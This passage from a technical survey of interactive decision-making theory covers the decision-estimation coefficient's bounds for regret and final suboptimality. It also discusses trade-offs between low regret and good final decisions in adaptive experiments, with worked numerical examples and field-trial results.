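Here f_M(π) is the mean reward of decision π under M, and π_M is the best decision under M. If no model satisfies the constraint, the value is 0. PAC-DEC(ε) is the largest value over all reference models that are mixtures of models in the class.

In Regret-DEC(ε), the learner must use a single distribution p both to earn reward and to gather information, and the opponent may also pick the reference model. These differences from PAC-DEC(ε) can only hurt the learner, so PAC-DEC(ε) is never larger than Regret-DEC(ε).

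In the K-armed bandit, the two coefficients have the same order. Suppose every arm in the reference model gives reward 1 with probability 1/2 and otherwise 0, and the opponent raises one arm's mean reward to 1/2 + Δ. Only pulls of that arm give information, about Δ² each. Fewer than half of the arms can have probability above 2/K under p, and the same is true of q, so at least one arm has probability at most 2/K under both. If the opponent raises that arm's mean reward, the constraint allows Δ to be about ε√(K/2), and the learner's expected loss is at least (1 − 2/K)Δ. Both coefficients are therefore at least of order ε√K, and the upper bound has the same order.

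The choice of reference matters in this calculation. Suppose the class contains only the K bandits with one better arm, and the reference must be one of them, say the bandit where arm 1 is better. The learner can then play arm 1, which is the best decision if the reference is right. Otherwise, the learner soon finds out from the rewards. Foster, Golowich and Han point out that the 2021 lower bound, which used only references from within the class, gives at most √T for this class. With the all-equal reference, the bound becomes √(KT), which is the correct order.

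### Upper and lower bounds

For a class of m models, the DEC gives these bounds, apart from constants and factors of log T:

| Criterion | No learner can guarantee less than | Estimation-to-Decisions guarantees at most |
|---|---|---|
| Final suboptimality | PAC-DEC(√(1/T)) | PAC-DEC(√(log m / T)) |
| Cumulative regret | T · Regret-DEC(√(1/T)) | T · Regret-DEC(√(log m / T)) |

The lower bounds assume that the coefficient is at least a constant times ε, which excludes only very easy problems. The upper bound on regret has an additional term of order √(T log m) and assumes that the coefficient does not fall too quickly as ε shrinks.

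The two criteria can now be compared through two functions of ε, Regret-DEC and PAC-DEC. If both are about ε√C, the limits are √(C/T) for final suboptimality and √(CT) for regret, so converting a regret bound into a final guarantee gives the right rate. If Regret-DEC is of larger order than PAC-DEC, no learner with low worst-case regret can match the best final decision through averaging.

The proofs give rates but not usable numerical bounds. For a million rounds, 1,000 models and δ = 0.05, the upper bound on final suboptimality uses a radius of about 0.07, while the lower bound uses a radius below 0.000005.

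### Why no learner can beat the PAC coefficient

Foster, Golowich and Han prove the lower bound on final suboptimality by finding two models that the learner cannot tell apart but that have different good decisions. Let V be the value of the game for some reference model M̄, with ε a small multiple of 1/√T.

1. Fix any learner and work out what it would do if M̄ were true. Let q be its average exploration over the T rounds and p the distribution of its output.
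2. Any model within ε of M̄ under q produces nearly the same data. If such a model is true, the probability that the output falls in any given set of decisions changes by at most 0.1.
3. Choose a model M₁ that is this close to M̄ under both q and p. Call a decision bad for a model if it loses at least V/16 there. If p picks a decision that is bad for M₁ at least half the time, the learner also does so at least 40 percent of the time when M₁ is true, and the proof is complete.
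4. Otherwise, discard the outputs that are bad for M₁ and call the remaining distribution p′. By the definition of V, some model M₂ is close to M̄ and makes p′ lose at least V on average.
5. On the decisions in p′, the mean rewards under M₁ and M₂ differ by at most 2ε on average. These decisions are nearly optimal under M₁ but lose about V under M₂, so the best reward under M₂ must exceed the best reward under M₁ by at least V/3.
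6. A decision that is good for both models would have to earn nearly V/3 more under M₂ than under M₁. Since the rewards nearly agree, this is rare. The output is therefore bad for M₁ or M₂ with probability at least 1/2, so it is bad for one of them with probability at least 1/4.

If that model is true, the learner outputs a bad decision with probability at least 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.15, so its expected final suboptimality is at least 0.15 × V/16, or about V/107.

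The pair of models depends on the learner, whereas the classical two-point method of statistics fixes both models in advance. With a fixed pair in a K-armed bandit, a learner could spend all its pulls on the two arms that matter, and the bound would lose its factor of K. Step 5 requires that the learner sees its rewards. When rewards are hidden, two models can produce the same data but assign different rewards to the decisions played, which is one reason the bounds for hidden rewards are looser.

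The regret proof cannot discard outputs in step 4 because the same decisions also supply the data. It first covers only references that belong to the class. It then shows that any learner with regret R on a class can be converted into one with regret of order R log T on the class plus one extra model. Applying the restricted result to the enlarged class extends it to every reference and adds a factor of log T to the bound.

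### Estimation-to-Decisions

The upper bounds come from an algorithm that plays this game in every round, using its latest estimate as the reference. For final decisions, each round of exploration has three steps:

1. **Estimate the model.** One method gives each model a weight proportional to the probability it assigned to the data so far, then averages the models with these weights. The estimate M̂ₜ is therefore a mixture and may lie outside the class.
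2. **Solve the game.** With M̂ₜ as the reference, compute the best output distribution pₜ and the best exploration distribution qₜ.
3. **Explore.** Play a decision drawn from qₜ, add the result to the data and store pₜ for later.

If the true model is within the allowed distance of M̂ₜ under qₜ, the opponent could have picked it, so pₜ loses at most the value of the game. With probability at least 1 − δ, the weighting method keeps the total squared distance between its estimates and the true model over all rounds at order log(m/δ), however the learner chose its decisions. Over J rounds the average is of order log(m/δ)/J, and by Markov's inequality at least half of the rounds have at most twice the average. The radius √(log m / T) comes from this bound. According to *Bellman-sufficient Information Complexity* (2026), this type of guarantee requires that the opponent's set always contains the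 true model and that the estimator's total error is bounded.

#### Why the output needs a test

The error bound covers only the sum over rounds, so any single estimate, even the last, can be far off, and the learner cannot tell which ones are. In a round with a bad estimate, the opponent could not pick the true model, so the game does not limit how much pₜ loses. Up to half of the stored distributions may be useless, so a random draw from them could fail half the time.

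The algorithm therefore picks about log₂(2/δ) of the stored rounds at random. With high probability, at least one of them is good. For each picked round, it plays qₜ as many times as there were exploration rounds in total. Because these plays all use the same distribution, they give an accurate second estimate of the model under qₜ. The algorithm then draws its final decision from the pₜ of the round whose two estimates agree best. For δ = 0.05 there are six candidates, so exploration uses a seventh of the run and testing uses the rest.

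The test checks the model used to compute the candidate pₜ without playing pₜ, whereas the test in a regret-to-PAC conversion plays each candidate and averages its rewards.

#### Controlling regret in the bad rounds

A learner minimizing regret cannot ignore the bad rounds, because their losses count too. Foster, Golowich and Han solve this by working in epochs that double in length. A similar test at the end of each epoch produces a smaller set of plausible models for the next. With high probability, this set contains the true model, and the best reward under the true model is not much higher than the best reward under any later estimate.

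In the game for regret, the opponent can also pick the reference M̂ₜ itself, so pₜ must do well if M̂ₜ is true. In a bad round, pₜ therefore earns close to the best reward under M̂ₜ, and the best reward under the true model is at most slightly higher. It may still earn less under the true model than under M̂ₜ. But because the learner observes rewards, any such difference adds to the estimator's error, which is small in total.

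### The revealing problem in two lines

In the previous section's example, an ordinary arm gives a reward of exactly 1/2, one unknown good arm gives 1/2 + α, and a reveal gives 0 but identifies the good arm with probability α². The DEC yields the best possible rates for both final suboptimality, T^(−1/2), and regret, T^(2/3).

Let the reference be a model in which every arm gives a reward of 1/2 and reveals never show anything. Under a reveal, the squared distance between this model and the model with gap α is about α². There are too many ordinary arms for them to give any useful information.

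When only the final decision counts, the learner always takes the revealing action while exploring, so the opponent can only choose models with α² ≤ ε². The learner then outputs any ordinary arm and loses at most ε. PAC-DEC(ε) is therefore about ε, which gives a final risk of about T^(−1/2).

For regret, suppose that the learner reveals with probability x and otherwise plays ordinary arms. The opponent can use any α up to ε/√x. The learner loses

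x/2 + α ≤ x/2 + ε/√x,

which is smallest at x = ε^(2/3), where it equals 1.5 · ε^(2/3). Regret-DEC(ε) is therefore of order ε^(2/3), which gives regret of order T · T^(−1/3) = T^(2/3). Other reference models change both results by at most a constant factor.

For a million rounds, ε is 0.001 and x is 0.01, so the learner should reveal in about 10,000 rounds. The low-regret learner in the previous section used the same number of reveals. The predicted regret is 15,000, while the true value is between 5,000 and 8,400. The predicted final suboptimality is 0.001, while the true value is 0.0004.

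The same mixture limits how far the two coefficients can differ in any problem. If the learner follows its exploration distribution with probability x and its output distribution otherwise, the opponent's radius becomes at most ε/√x and the exploration adds at most x to the loss. Up to constant factors,

Regret-DEC(ε) ≤ min over x of [x + PAC-DEC(ε/√x)].

When PAC-DEC(ε) is about ε, the right-hand side is of order ε^(2/3). This is explore-then-commit again, but with the exploration spread evenly over the run. The inequality can be tight, as in the revealing problem.

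This problem also shows why the opponent is allowed to pick the reference itself. Suppose the learner knows that α = ε^(2/3). If it reveals slightly more often than a fraction ε^(2/3) of the time, every model in the class is too far from the reference for the opponent to pick. If the opponent could not pick the reference either, the value would be 0, even though revealing adds regret. Foster, Golowich and Han construct a class for which leaving out this option lowers the coefficient from order ε^(2/3) to order ε. This would suggest regret of order √T, although the best possible regret is of order T^(2/3).

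### Values for standard problems

Foster, Golowich and Han tabulate Regret-DEC and the resulting lower bounds for many standard problems. The table below compares these bounds with the best known rates for four of these problems, ignoring constants and logarithms. The last column gives the algorithm's upper bound. For a class with a fixed number of parameters, the number of parameters replaces log m. It is about K for K arms, d for linear bandits and HS²A for reinforcement learning with S states, A actions and H steps, where total reward per episode is at most 1.

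| Problem | Regret-DEC(ε) | Lower bound from the DEC | Best known regret | Upper bound from the DEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-armed bandit | ε√K | √(KT) | √(KT) | K√T |
| Linear bandit in d dimensions | ε√d | √(dT) | d√T | d√T |
| Lipschitz bandit on a d-dimensional cube | ε^(2/(d+2)) | T^((d+1)/(d+2)) | T^((d+1)/(d+2)) | no fixed number of parameters |
| Reinforcement learning with finitely many states | ε√(HSA) | √(HSAT) | √(HSAT) | HSA√(ST) |

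The lower bound is correct for K-armed bandits and for reinforcement learning with finitely many states, where the upper bound is too high. For linear bandits, the upper bound is correct and the lower bound is too small by a factor of √d. The entry for reinforcement learning with linear structure, √(dT), is also too small, since linear bandits are the one-step case of that problem.

The table's rate for finitely many states matches the leading term in *Closing the Log Gap* (2026), which proves regret of order √(H³SAT) + H³S²A(log T)² over T episodes when each step's reward can be as high as 1. Dividing the leading term by H to match the table's scale gives √(HSAT). Earlier bounds had an extra logarithmic factor in this term. With 10 states, 2 actions and 5 steps, however, the second term is larger until about 100 billion episodes, ignoring constants.

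In a Lipschitz bandit, nearby decisions have similar rewards. A region where the reward is higher by Δ must be about Δ wide, so a d-dimensional cube has room for about Δ^(−d) separate regions, which act like arms. Substituting K = Δ^(−d) into Δ = ε√K gives Δ = ε^(2/(d+2)). In one dimension this is ε^(2/3), the same as in the revealing problem, and regret is again of order T^(2/3). However, PAC-DEC now has the same order, because the argument for K arms applies to both coefficients. The best final suboptimality is therefore of order T^(−1/3), and requiring low regret does not make it worse. A regret rate of T^(2/3) alone therefore does not show that low regret and low final suboptimality conflict.

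Some problems have a threshold instead of a rate. If K arms give noiseless rewards of 0 or 1, the coefficient stays constant as ε shrinks to about 1/√K and then drops to 0, because the learner needs about K pulls to find a good arm and no exploration after that. In reinforcement learning, if only the optimal value function is known to be linear in d features, the threshold is exponentially small in d or H, so the learner may need exponentially many episodes. If the transitions are also deterministic, the lower bound on regret is only d.

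### A price on information instead of a limit

The 2021 version of the coefficient, now called the offset DEC, has no radius. The opponent may pick any model but pays γ for each unit of squared distance from the reference:

min over p of max over M of E[f_M(π_M) − f_M(π) − γ · D²(M(π), M̄(π))], with π drawn from p.

For K-armed bandits, the offset decision-estimation coefficient (DEC) is about K/γ. The corresponding regret bound is the larger of T times the offset DEC and γ log m, with γ chosen to make this as small as possible. The version with a radius is called the constrained DEC.

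In optimisation, limiting information and penalising it often give equivalent problems. One direction of this equivalence holds here, in that the constrained DEC is at most the offset DEC plus γε² for any γ, up to constants and a term of order ε. For K arms, the offset DEC is of order K/γ, and K/γ + γε² is smallest at γ = √K/ε, where it equals 2ε√K.

The other direction depends on the criterion. When only the final decision matters, exploration is not penalized, so the learner can mix the best exploration distributions for ε = 1, 0.71, 0.5, 0.35 and so on. With γ = 1,000 this takes 22 distributions. Mixing reduces the information from each by only a logarithmic factor, and at least one of them is suited to detecting whichever model the opponent picks. The offset and constrained versions therefore agree up to logarithmic factors, except when the constrained coefficient falls faster than ε.

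A learner that wants low regret incurs the loss from every component of such a mixture. Suppose that the gap in the revealing problem is 1/2 and a reveal succeeds with probability 0.001, whatever the gap. Under the constrained version with a million rounds, the learner needs to reveal with probability just above 0.001, so it makes about 1,000 reveals and has a regret of about 500. Under the offset version, the opponent can pick a model that the data would easily rule out, as long as the learner's loss exceeds the penalty set by γ. The learner must reveal more often to raise the penalty above the loss, and the resulting regret bound is about 32,000 even with the best γ.

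The 2021 bounds reduce this problem by excluding models whose best reward is far above that of the reference. The constrained DEC does this automatically. Foster, Golowich and Han give a class with two gap sizes where the older bound still grows like T^(5/8), while theirs grows like √T. For a million rounds, these rates are about 5,600 and 1,000, ignoring constants.

Chen, Mei and Bai independently discovered the offset DEC for final decisions in 2022 and called it the explorative DEC. They also defined a DEC for reward-free exploration. One family of Estimation-to-Decisions algorithms covers regret, final decisions and reward-free exploration. An extension learns a model that is accurate for every policy, which they use to find equilibria in multi-player games. The constrained bounds are always at least as tight as the offset ones.

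*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) uses a compromise between the two versions, the fuzzy DEC, in which the opponent chooses a distribution over models and only the average squared distance is limited. The opponent can then give probability 1/2 to a model at squared distance 2ε², which the constrained version would exclude, and that model contributes half of its loss.

### The cost of estimating the model

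The upper and lower bounds are the same function evaluated at different radii, √(log m / T) and √(1/T). When this coefficient is of order ε, the bounds differ by a factor of √(log m) in regret and log m in the number of rounds. Neither bound is tight in every problem, as the table shows for K-armed and linear bandits.

Chen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction*, trace the gap to the proof of the lower bound, which compares models two at a time. The resulting bound reflects how hard it is to get informative data but not how much the learner has to find out. In a linear bandit, for example, each decision is a vector and its mean reward is the inner product with an unknown vector θ. If θ has length ε, a random unit vector has a squared mean reward of about ε²/d, so ruling out one particular θ takes about d/ε² rounds. But the number of possible directions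 is exponential in d, and identifying the right one takes about d times as much information, so the true sample complexity is about d²/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, d/ε² is 10,000 and d²/ε² is a million.

Fano's method, a standard tool in statistics, accounts for the number of possibilities, but its usual form does not apply to a learner that chooses its own data. Chen and colleagues extend it by asking how often the learner would succeed on "ghost data" drawn from a reference distribution unrelated to the true model. If the learner would succeed very rarely on ghost data, the real data must differ greatly from the ghost data for it to succeed often. Their interactive Fano method recovers the DEC lower bound as a special case. Combined with an argument that tracks information over all T rounds, it also gives the correct lower bound of d/√T on final suboptimality for linear bandits.

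#### Counting blind guesses

The method leads to a second coefficient, the fractional covering number N(Δ). It is the inverse of the probability that a decision drawn from a distribution p is within Δ of the best, for the best p and the worst model. This is roughly the number of guesses a learner without data needs to find a good decision. For K arms it is at most K, since a uniform guess finds the best arm with probability 1/K. For linear bandits it is exponential in d.

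If each round gives a bounded amount of information, every learner needs a number of rounds at least proportional to log N(2Δ) to bring its average regret down to Δ. N(Δ/2)/Δ² rounds are enough, up to logarithmic factors. The gap between these bounds is exponential, but together they imply that, for any set of possible reward functions, a bandit problem with normal noise is learnable in a finite number of rounds if and only if N(Δ) is finite for every Δ > 0. If the reward can be any continuous function on an interval, N(Δ) is infinite, which agrees with the earlier finding that no single rate holds for all such functions.

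Together, the two coefficients give much tighter bounds. Let T_DEC be the number of rounds that the DEC lower bound requires for average regret Δ. If the class is convex, meaning that every mixture of its models is also in it, and each round gives a bounded amount of information, the true number of rounds is at least the larger of T_DEC and log N(2Δ), and at most

T_DEC · log N(Δ/2),

up to logarithms and a regularity condition on the DEC. The upper bound is at most about the square of the lower bound. For linear bandits it is d/Δ² times d, which is the true rate.

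The gain is largest when the models are complicated but the good decisions are easy to describe. For concave reward functions in d dimensions, the logarithm of the number of models needed to approximate the class grows exponentially with d, but log N grows only about linearly. In a contextual bandit, log N can stay finite even when there are infinitely many contexts.

The convexity condition holds for K-armed, linear and concave bandits, but usually not for reinforcement learning, because a mixture of Markov decision processes is generally not a Markov decision process. For a nonconvex class, the upper bound uses the DEC of all mixtures, which can be far larger. Chen and colleagues note that this is sometimes unavoidable, because for some problems with partly hidden states the number of rounds needed is not polynomial in T_DEC and the logarithm of the number of decisions.

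#### Work since 2025

The learner can also shrink the estimation term by estimating less than the whole model. *An Improved Model-Free Decision-Estimation Coefficient with Applications in Adversarial MDPs* (2025) uses coarser descriptions of the environment, each of which can cover many models, so the logarithm of the number of descriptions replaces log m. For contextual bandits, *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) instead uses a coefficient designed for offline estimators, which fit a fixed dataset and do not need an error bound that holds in every round against changing data. The learner balances the reward it would lose under its current estimate against how well its decisions cover those of a set of benchmark distributions.

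The lower bounds are also weak at high confidence. Chen and colleagues prove a version in which the learner has a large loss with probability at least δ/2, but the radius is of order √(δ/T). When the coefficient is proportional to ε, this lower bound on the loss shrinks with δ, even though a learner needs more data to succeed with probability 1 − δ when δ is smaller. *Risk level dependent Minimax Quantile lower bounds for Interactive Statistical Decision Making* (2025) keeps δ explicit in its bounds on the worst-case quantiles of the loss. *Generalizing the Fano inequality further* (2026) bounds the upper tail of the loss when the model is drawn from a known distribution.

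## Which guarantee should an experiment aim for, and can one learner serve both?

The answer depends on who is harmed by bad choices during exploration and on how many people will receive the final decision. Bad choices do more harm in trials on severely ill patients than in tests of skin cream. Similarly, a live website loses a sale when it shows a customer a bad page, but a simulator uses the same computing time on good and bad options. Bubeck and colleagues began studying final suboptimality because of simulators, specifically programs that choose a move in Go by simulating how the game might continue. Those programs used low-regret learners to decide what to simulate, even though simulating a bad move takes no more computing time than simulating a good one.

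Most experiments fall between these extremes. Suppose that T people take part and N others later receive the final decision. The total expected loss is then

Reg(T) + N · Risk(T).

If N is 0, only regret matters, and as N grows the final decision matters more and more.

### The worst case and an easier case

On the hardest K-armed bandits, MOSS comes within a constant factor of the best possible result on both cumulative regret and final suboptimality, if it outputs the arm it played in a randomly chosen round. This one learner is therefore nearly optimal for every number N of later recipients, with a total loss of order √(KT) + N√(K/T). If N is fixed and the experimenter can choose T, the sum is smallest at T = N, where the two terms are equal. With 10 arms and 100,000 later recipients, each term is then about 1,000, ignoring constants.

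On a fixed bandit with clear gaps, a learner that keeps exploring eventually makes better final decisions than a low-regret learner, so the extra exploration is worthwhile if the final decision applies to enough later recipients.

Simulations show how many recipients this can take. Kasy and Sautmann (2021), in *Adaptive Treatment Assignment in Experiments for Policy Choice*, used the success rates from three published field experiments in development economics as the true means. They compared an even split, Thompson sampling and their own method, exploration sampling. If p is the current probability that a treatment is best, Thompson sampling gives that treatment a share p of the next participants. Exploration sampling makes the share proportional to p(1 − p), which moves participants from the leading treatment to its closest rivals and never gives the leader more than half.

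For the experiment by Ashraf, Berry and Shapiro, the simulation had 1,000 participants in ten waves and 100,000 runs. Multiplying the reported losses by the number of people affected gives the total number of successes lost:

| Method | Loss per participant | Loss per later recipient | Total loss, N = 10,000 | Total loss, N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 0.1776 | 0.0051 | 229 | 5,278 |
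| Thompson sampling | 0.0416 | 0.0013 | 55 | 1,342 |
| Exploration sampling | 0.0701 | 0.0008 | 78 | 870 |

Thompson sampling is better for 10,000 later recipients and exploration sampling is better for a million. They break even at about 57,000, though rounding in the reported losses means the figure could be anywhere from 48,000 to 71,000. The same calculation gives about 23,000 in a second experiment. In the third, the two methods' final decisions were too similar to calculate a reliable break-even point from the rounded figures. The even split was worst on both criteria in all three experiments because it kept assigning people to clearly bad treatments.

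### A field trial with 10,000 farmers

Kasy and Sautmann also ran exploration sampling in the field. Precision Agriculture for Development, a non-profit that advises farmers by phone, wanted to find the best way to enrol rice farmers in one Indian state. The trial compared six options, which combined an automated call at 10 am or 6:30 pm with no text message beforehand, a message an hour ahead or a message up to 24 hours ahead. A call counted as a success if the farmer answered five questions. From June 2019, the researchers called 10,000 numbers in 17 waves, using each wave's results to set the share of numbers assigned to each option in the next.

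The trial made 3,931 of its calls at 10 am with a text message an hour ahead, and 19.3 percent of them succeeded. It made only 366 calls at 6:30 pm without a message, and 14.5 percent of those succeeded. Overall, 18.04 percent of calls succeeded. Kasy and Sautmann estimate that an even split would have achieved 17.15 percent, or 89 fewer successes. If the leading method's true success rate was 19.3 percent, the trial had about 120 fewer successes than it would have had using that method for every call, and an even split would have had about 210 fewer. The even-split figures are estimated from the adaptive trial's own data, because no separate group of calls was split evenly.

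At the end of the experiment, the leading method had a 75 percent probability of being the best. Thompson sampling would have assigned 75 percent of the next wave to it and 13 percent to the method next most likely to be the best. Exploration sampling would have assigned 45 percent to the leader and 27 percent to the runner-up.

There is a 25 percent chance that the leader is the wrong choice, but if so, the rivals are probably only slightly better. By a normal approximation to the published estimates, using the leader loses at most about 0.0015 successes per call in expectation. That is 15 successes over another 10,000 calls, far fewer than the trial itself lost, but 1,500 over a million calls.

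### Learners with adjustable exploration

Several algorithms have a setting that controls how far they favour regret over the final decision.

An A/B test compares two versions of something, such as a web page. *Bridging the gap between regret minimization and best arm identification* (Degenne, Nedelec and colleagues, 2018) modifies UCB for such tests. The modified algorithm, UCB_α, chooses arms using confidence intervals α times as wide as the ones it uses to decide when to stop. With α = 1, it keeps the two upper limits nearly equal, so the intervals may never separate and there is no guaranteed stopping time. With α above 1, the narrower stopping intervals eventually separate.

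A simplified calculation, which treats each average as equal to its true mean and ignores slowly changing logarithms, shows how much longer the test takes when the learner reduces regret. When the learner stops, the two stopping margins add up to the gap Δ, and α times their difference also equals Δ. For α = 3, the margins are Δ/3 for the better arm and 2Δ/3 for the worse one. The number of pulls of each arm is inversely proportional to the square of its margin, so the better arm gets four times as many pulls as the worse one. Compared with an even split that uses the same intervals, the test takes 41 percent longer and has 44 percent less regret. For α = 1.5, it takes 4.7 times as long as the even split and has 64 percent less regret.

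The proved bounds are much less favourable. As δ shrinks, Degenne and colleagues bound the regret of UCB_α by about (8σ²/Δ) · c · ln(1/δ), where σ² is the variance of the rewards and c grows from 1 towards 4 as α increases from 1 to 3. The regret bound for explore-then-commit has c = 2. UCB_α has a smaller regret bound only when α is less than 1.83, and its bound on test length is then more than six times that of explore-then-commit. In simulations with two arms whose rewards were normally distributed, UCB_α with a small α had lower regret and took longer to decide, as expected.

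**A fixed number of rounds.** For experiments whose length is set in advance, Zhong, Cheung and Tan (2021), in *Achieving the Pareto Frontier of Regret Minimization and Best Arm Identification*, prove how much regret a low error probability requires. The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes in which one criterion can improve only if the other gets worse. Consider all K-armed bandits with rewards between 0 and 1 and gaps of at least Δ. If a learner outputs a wrong arm with probability at most e^(−φ)/4 on every such bandit, its regret on at least one of them is at least

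φ(K − 1)/(8Δ).

With 10 arms and Δ = 0.1, each tenfold reduction in the error probability raises this lower bound by 26.

The bound also suggests how exploration should change with N. A wrong arm loses at least Δ for each of the N later recipients, so a learner that just meets the error limit has a total loss of at least about φ(K − 1)/(8Δ) + NΔe^(−φ)/4. This is smallest at φ = ln(2NΔ²/(K − 1)). For N = 10,000, the best error probability is about 1.1 percent and the regret bound is 35. For N = 1,000,000, the best error probability is about 0.011 percent and the regret bound is 87. With a hundred times as many recipients, the best error probability is a hundred times lower, but the regret bound is only 2.5 times higher.

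The algorithm of Zhong and colleagues has a parameter γ that sets the width of its confidence margins. With γ = (ln T)/T, regret grows logarithmically on any fixed bandit. With a much smaller γ, the error probability falls exponentially, but regret is much higher. No single γ is best for both regret and error probability, and the lower bound shows that no other algorithm can avoid this tradeoff.

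They compared their algorithm with UCB_α on data built from ratings of 22 films and from tests of 109 compounds against a protein involved in cancer research. Their algorithm needed fewer rounds and had lower regret, with wrong answers in under 1 percent of runs. However, the comparison favours their algorithm because it runs for a preset number of rounds, while UCB_α has to certify its answer before it stops.

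Qin and Russo (2024), in *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments*, let the experimenter stop at any time and give one treatment to everyone else in a population of known size n. They count regret over the whole population and add a cost c for each person in the experimental phase, because companies want to finish experiments quickly. Google Analytics and the clothing service Stitch Fix both described running a bandit algorithm for a while and then committing to one option.

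Their analysis fixes the bandit and lets the population grow without bound. The experimental phase then takes a number of rounds proportional to ln n, and the costs affect the best way to run it only through β, the share of rounds given to the best arm. For any β, the learner should divide the other rounds so that the evidence against every inferior arm grows at the same rate. As c grows large, β approaches the best share for fixed-confidence identification. As c goes to 0, β goes to 1, and the result approaches Lai and Robbins's formula for regret.

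For any β of at least 1/3, a learner can provably keep its experiment within 1/(1 − β) times the shortest possible length and its regret within 1/β times the lowest possible regret. With β = 1/2, neither is more than twice its minimum. Reaching the minimum regret exactly would require an experiment whose length grows faster than ln n, because a learner that has committed can no longer correct a mistake.

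With two arms, the trade-off has a simple formula. For normal rewards, the experiment needs about 2σ² ln n / (Δ²β(1 − β)) rounds and has a regret of about 2σ² ln n / (Δβ). With Δ = 0.1, σ² = 1/4 and a population of one million, this gives:

| Share of rounds for the better arm | Length of the experiment | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,763 | 138 |
| 80% | 4,317 | 86 |
| 90% | 7,675 | 77 |
| 99% | 69,800 | 70 |

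The lowest possible regret by this formula is 69. Going from 50 to 80 percent makes the experiment 56 percent longer and reduces regret by 38 percent. Going from 90 to 99 percent makes it nine times as long and reduces regret by only 9 percent. The stopping rule limits the probability of committing to the wrong arm to 1/n, so later recipients lose at most 0.1 in total.

These figures use only the leading term. At this population size, the extra terms in the paper's stopping rule make the experiment about four times as long. Qin and Russo warn that their results do not apply to small populations, very costly experiments or nearly undetectable differences. In those cases, it can be better to commit quickly to a treatment that may not be the best.

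One algorithm, top-two Thompson sampling, can achieve all these trade-offs. It draws an arm by Thompson sampling, redraws until it gets a different arm, and plays the first arm with probability β and the other arm otherwise. In large populations, exploration sampling is equivalent to this method with β = 1/2.

### When the experiment must also measure each treatment

A good final decision doesn't require an accurate estimate of every arm, but a regulator may want to know how much worse a rejected drug was, and a company may want to know whether a new feature's benefit justifies its price. Simchi-Levi and Wang (2023), in *Multi-armed Bandit Experimental Design*, study the trade-off between regret and the accuracy of the estimated differences between arms. They derive a necessary and sufficient condition for a design to be Pareto optimal and give a design that can be adjusted to reach different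 points on the Pareto frontier.

Low regret conflicts more with estimating every arm's mean accurately than with making a good final decision. Making n pulls of an arm with gap Δ adds nΔ to regret and lets the learner estimate the arm's mean to within about 1/√n. Halving the error therefore takes four times as much regret from that arm, even when the arm is so clearly bad that the learner no longer needs to pull it to make a decision. The 2025 journal version of *Multi-armed Bandit Experimental Design* extends the approach to clinical trials that assign patients in a small number of batches.

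Adaptive sampling can also improve estimates, as Lin, Ham and Bojinov (2026) discuss in *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling*. Neyman allocation pulls each arm in proportion to the standard deviation of its rewards. For two arms with success probabilities 0.5 and 0.05, the shares are about 70 and 30 percent, and the sum of the squared errors is 13 percent lower than with an even split. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.5, the shares are almost equal and the gain is negligible. Because the shares depend on how variable the arms are, not on which is better, most participants may be assigned to the worse arm. The learner also has to estimate the variances while sampling.

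Other recent work extends the trade-off to more complicated experiments. In *Adaptive Combinatorial Experimental Design* (Hongrui, Cao and Xu, 2026), the learner chooses several arms at once. If it sees each arm's reward instead of only the total, it can achieve a much better combination of regret and accuracy, mainly because its estimates improve. *Design-Based Bandits Under Network Interference* (2025) derives a frontier for experiments in which one person's treatment affects other people's outcomes, as can happen on a social network.

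### When the next task is different

So far, we have assumed that later recipients want the same thing as the participants, but experimenters often change the goal after seeing the data. Xu, Zhang and Murphy (2024), in *The Fallacy of Minimizing Cumulative Regret in the Sequential Task Setting*, give the example of a health app whose initial goal is to encourage healthy behaviour. After the study, an expert notices that few users respond to the app's messages and adds the response rate to the goal.

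Consider two treatments and two outcomes. Treatment 1 has a mean of 0.5 on both outcomes. Treatment 2 is worse by a fixed amount on the first outcome, and on the second it is either slightly better or slightly worse than treatment 1. A learner that wants low regret on the first outcome avoids treatment 2, but only data from treatment 2 can show which treatment is better on the second outcome. If the learner uses treatment 2 in n rounds, its regret is proportional to n, and it cannot reliably detect a difference smaller than about 1/√n. Xu and colleagues therefore prove that, in the worst case,

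Risk · √Reg

cannot fall below a constant, where Risk now refers to the second task. When the task stays the same, the corresponding limit applies to Risk · Reg, which allows regret of order √T and final suboptimality of order 1/√T together. When the task changes, regret of order √T forces a final suboptimality of at least order T^(−1/4). After 10,000 rounds, that is 0.1 instead of 0.01, ignoring constants.

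The same limit applies when the second task has the same goal but can use more information. Suppose an app first chooses one treatment for all users and later adapts the treatment to how well each user slept. Treatment 1 may be best on average while treatment 2 is better after a bad night. A learner with low regret in the first task collects too little data on treatment 2 to discover this.

The lower bound applies even to algorithms designed with full knowledge of both tasks, because the useful data come only from rounds that lose reward in the first task. The revealing problem has the same structure, and the best trade-off here has the same 2/3 exponent.

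Xu and colleagues propose mixing a low-regret learner with random exploration in a fraction α of the rounds. Regret is then of order αT, and final suboptimality is of order 1/√(αT), as long as αT is at least of order √T. With N later recipients, the total loss is smallest when there are about N^(2/3) random rounds. If N^(2/3) is larger than T, the learner should explore in every round. For T = 10,000, ignoring constants and the number of treatments, the totals are:

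| Random rounds | Total loss, N = 10,000 | Total loss, N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,100 | 100,100 |
| 464 | 930 | 46,900 |
| 10,000 | 10,100 | 20,000 |

With 10,000 later recipients, 464 random rounds are best, but 100 do almost as well. With a million recipients, exploring throughout reduces the loss to a fifth of what 100 random rounds would give.

For a long first task, with T above N^(4/3), Xu and colleagues recommend no extra exploration, but their theorem does not support this because it requires at least about √T random rounds. On the two treatments above, UCB would use treatment 2 only about ln T times, which is far too few. In their simulations, plain UCB's average regret fell in the first task, but its final suboptimality in the second did not improve. When UCB explored at random in 10 percent of rounds, its final suboptimality went to zero, but its average regret in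 the first task levelled off at a constant. A safer rule for a long first task is to keep about √T random rounds, which leaves regret at order √T.

Outcomes can also change between tasks, for example when a treatment works less well in a new population. No amount of data from the first task can then guarantee a good decision in the second. Xu and colleagues instead compare the learner with the policy that performs best under the worst change of a limited size, and prove the same kind of trade-off.

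Repeating the process may not solve the problem. If rewards follow a neural network with one hidden layer, there are sequences of tasks in which an optimistic learner that minimises regret within each task still loses at least a constant amount on every task, however long the tasks are. The number of such tasks can be exponential in the width of the network. This happens because the learner collects data near each task's best policy, while the next task requires data from elsewhere.
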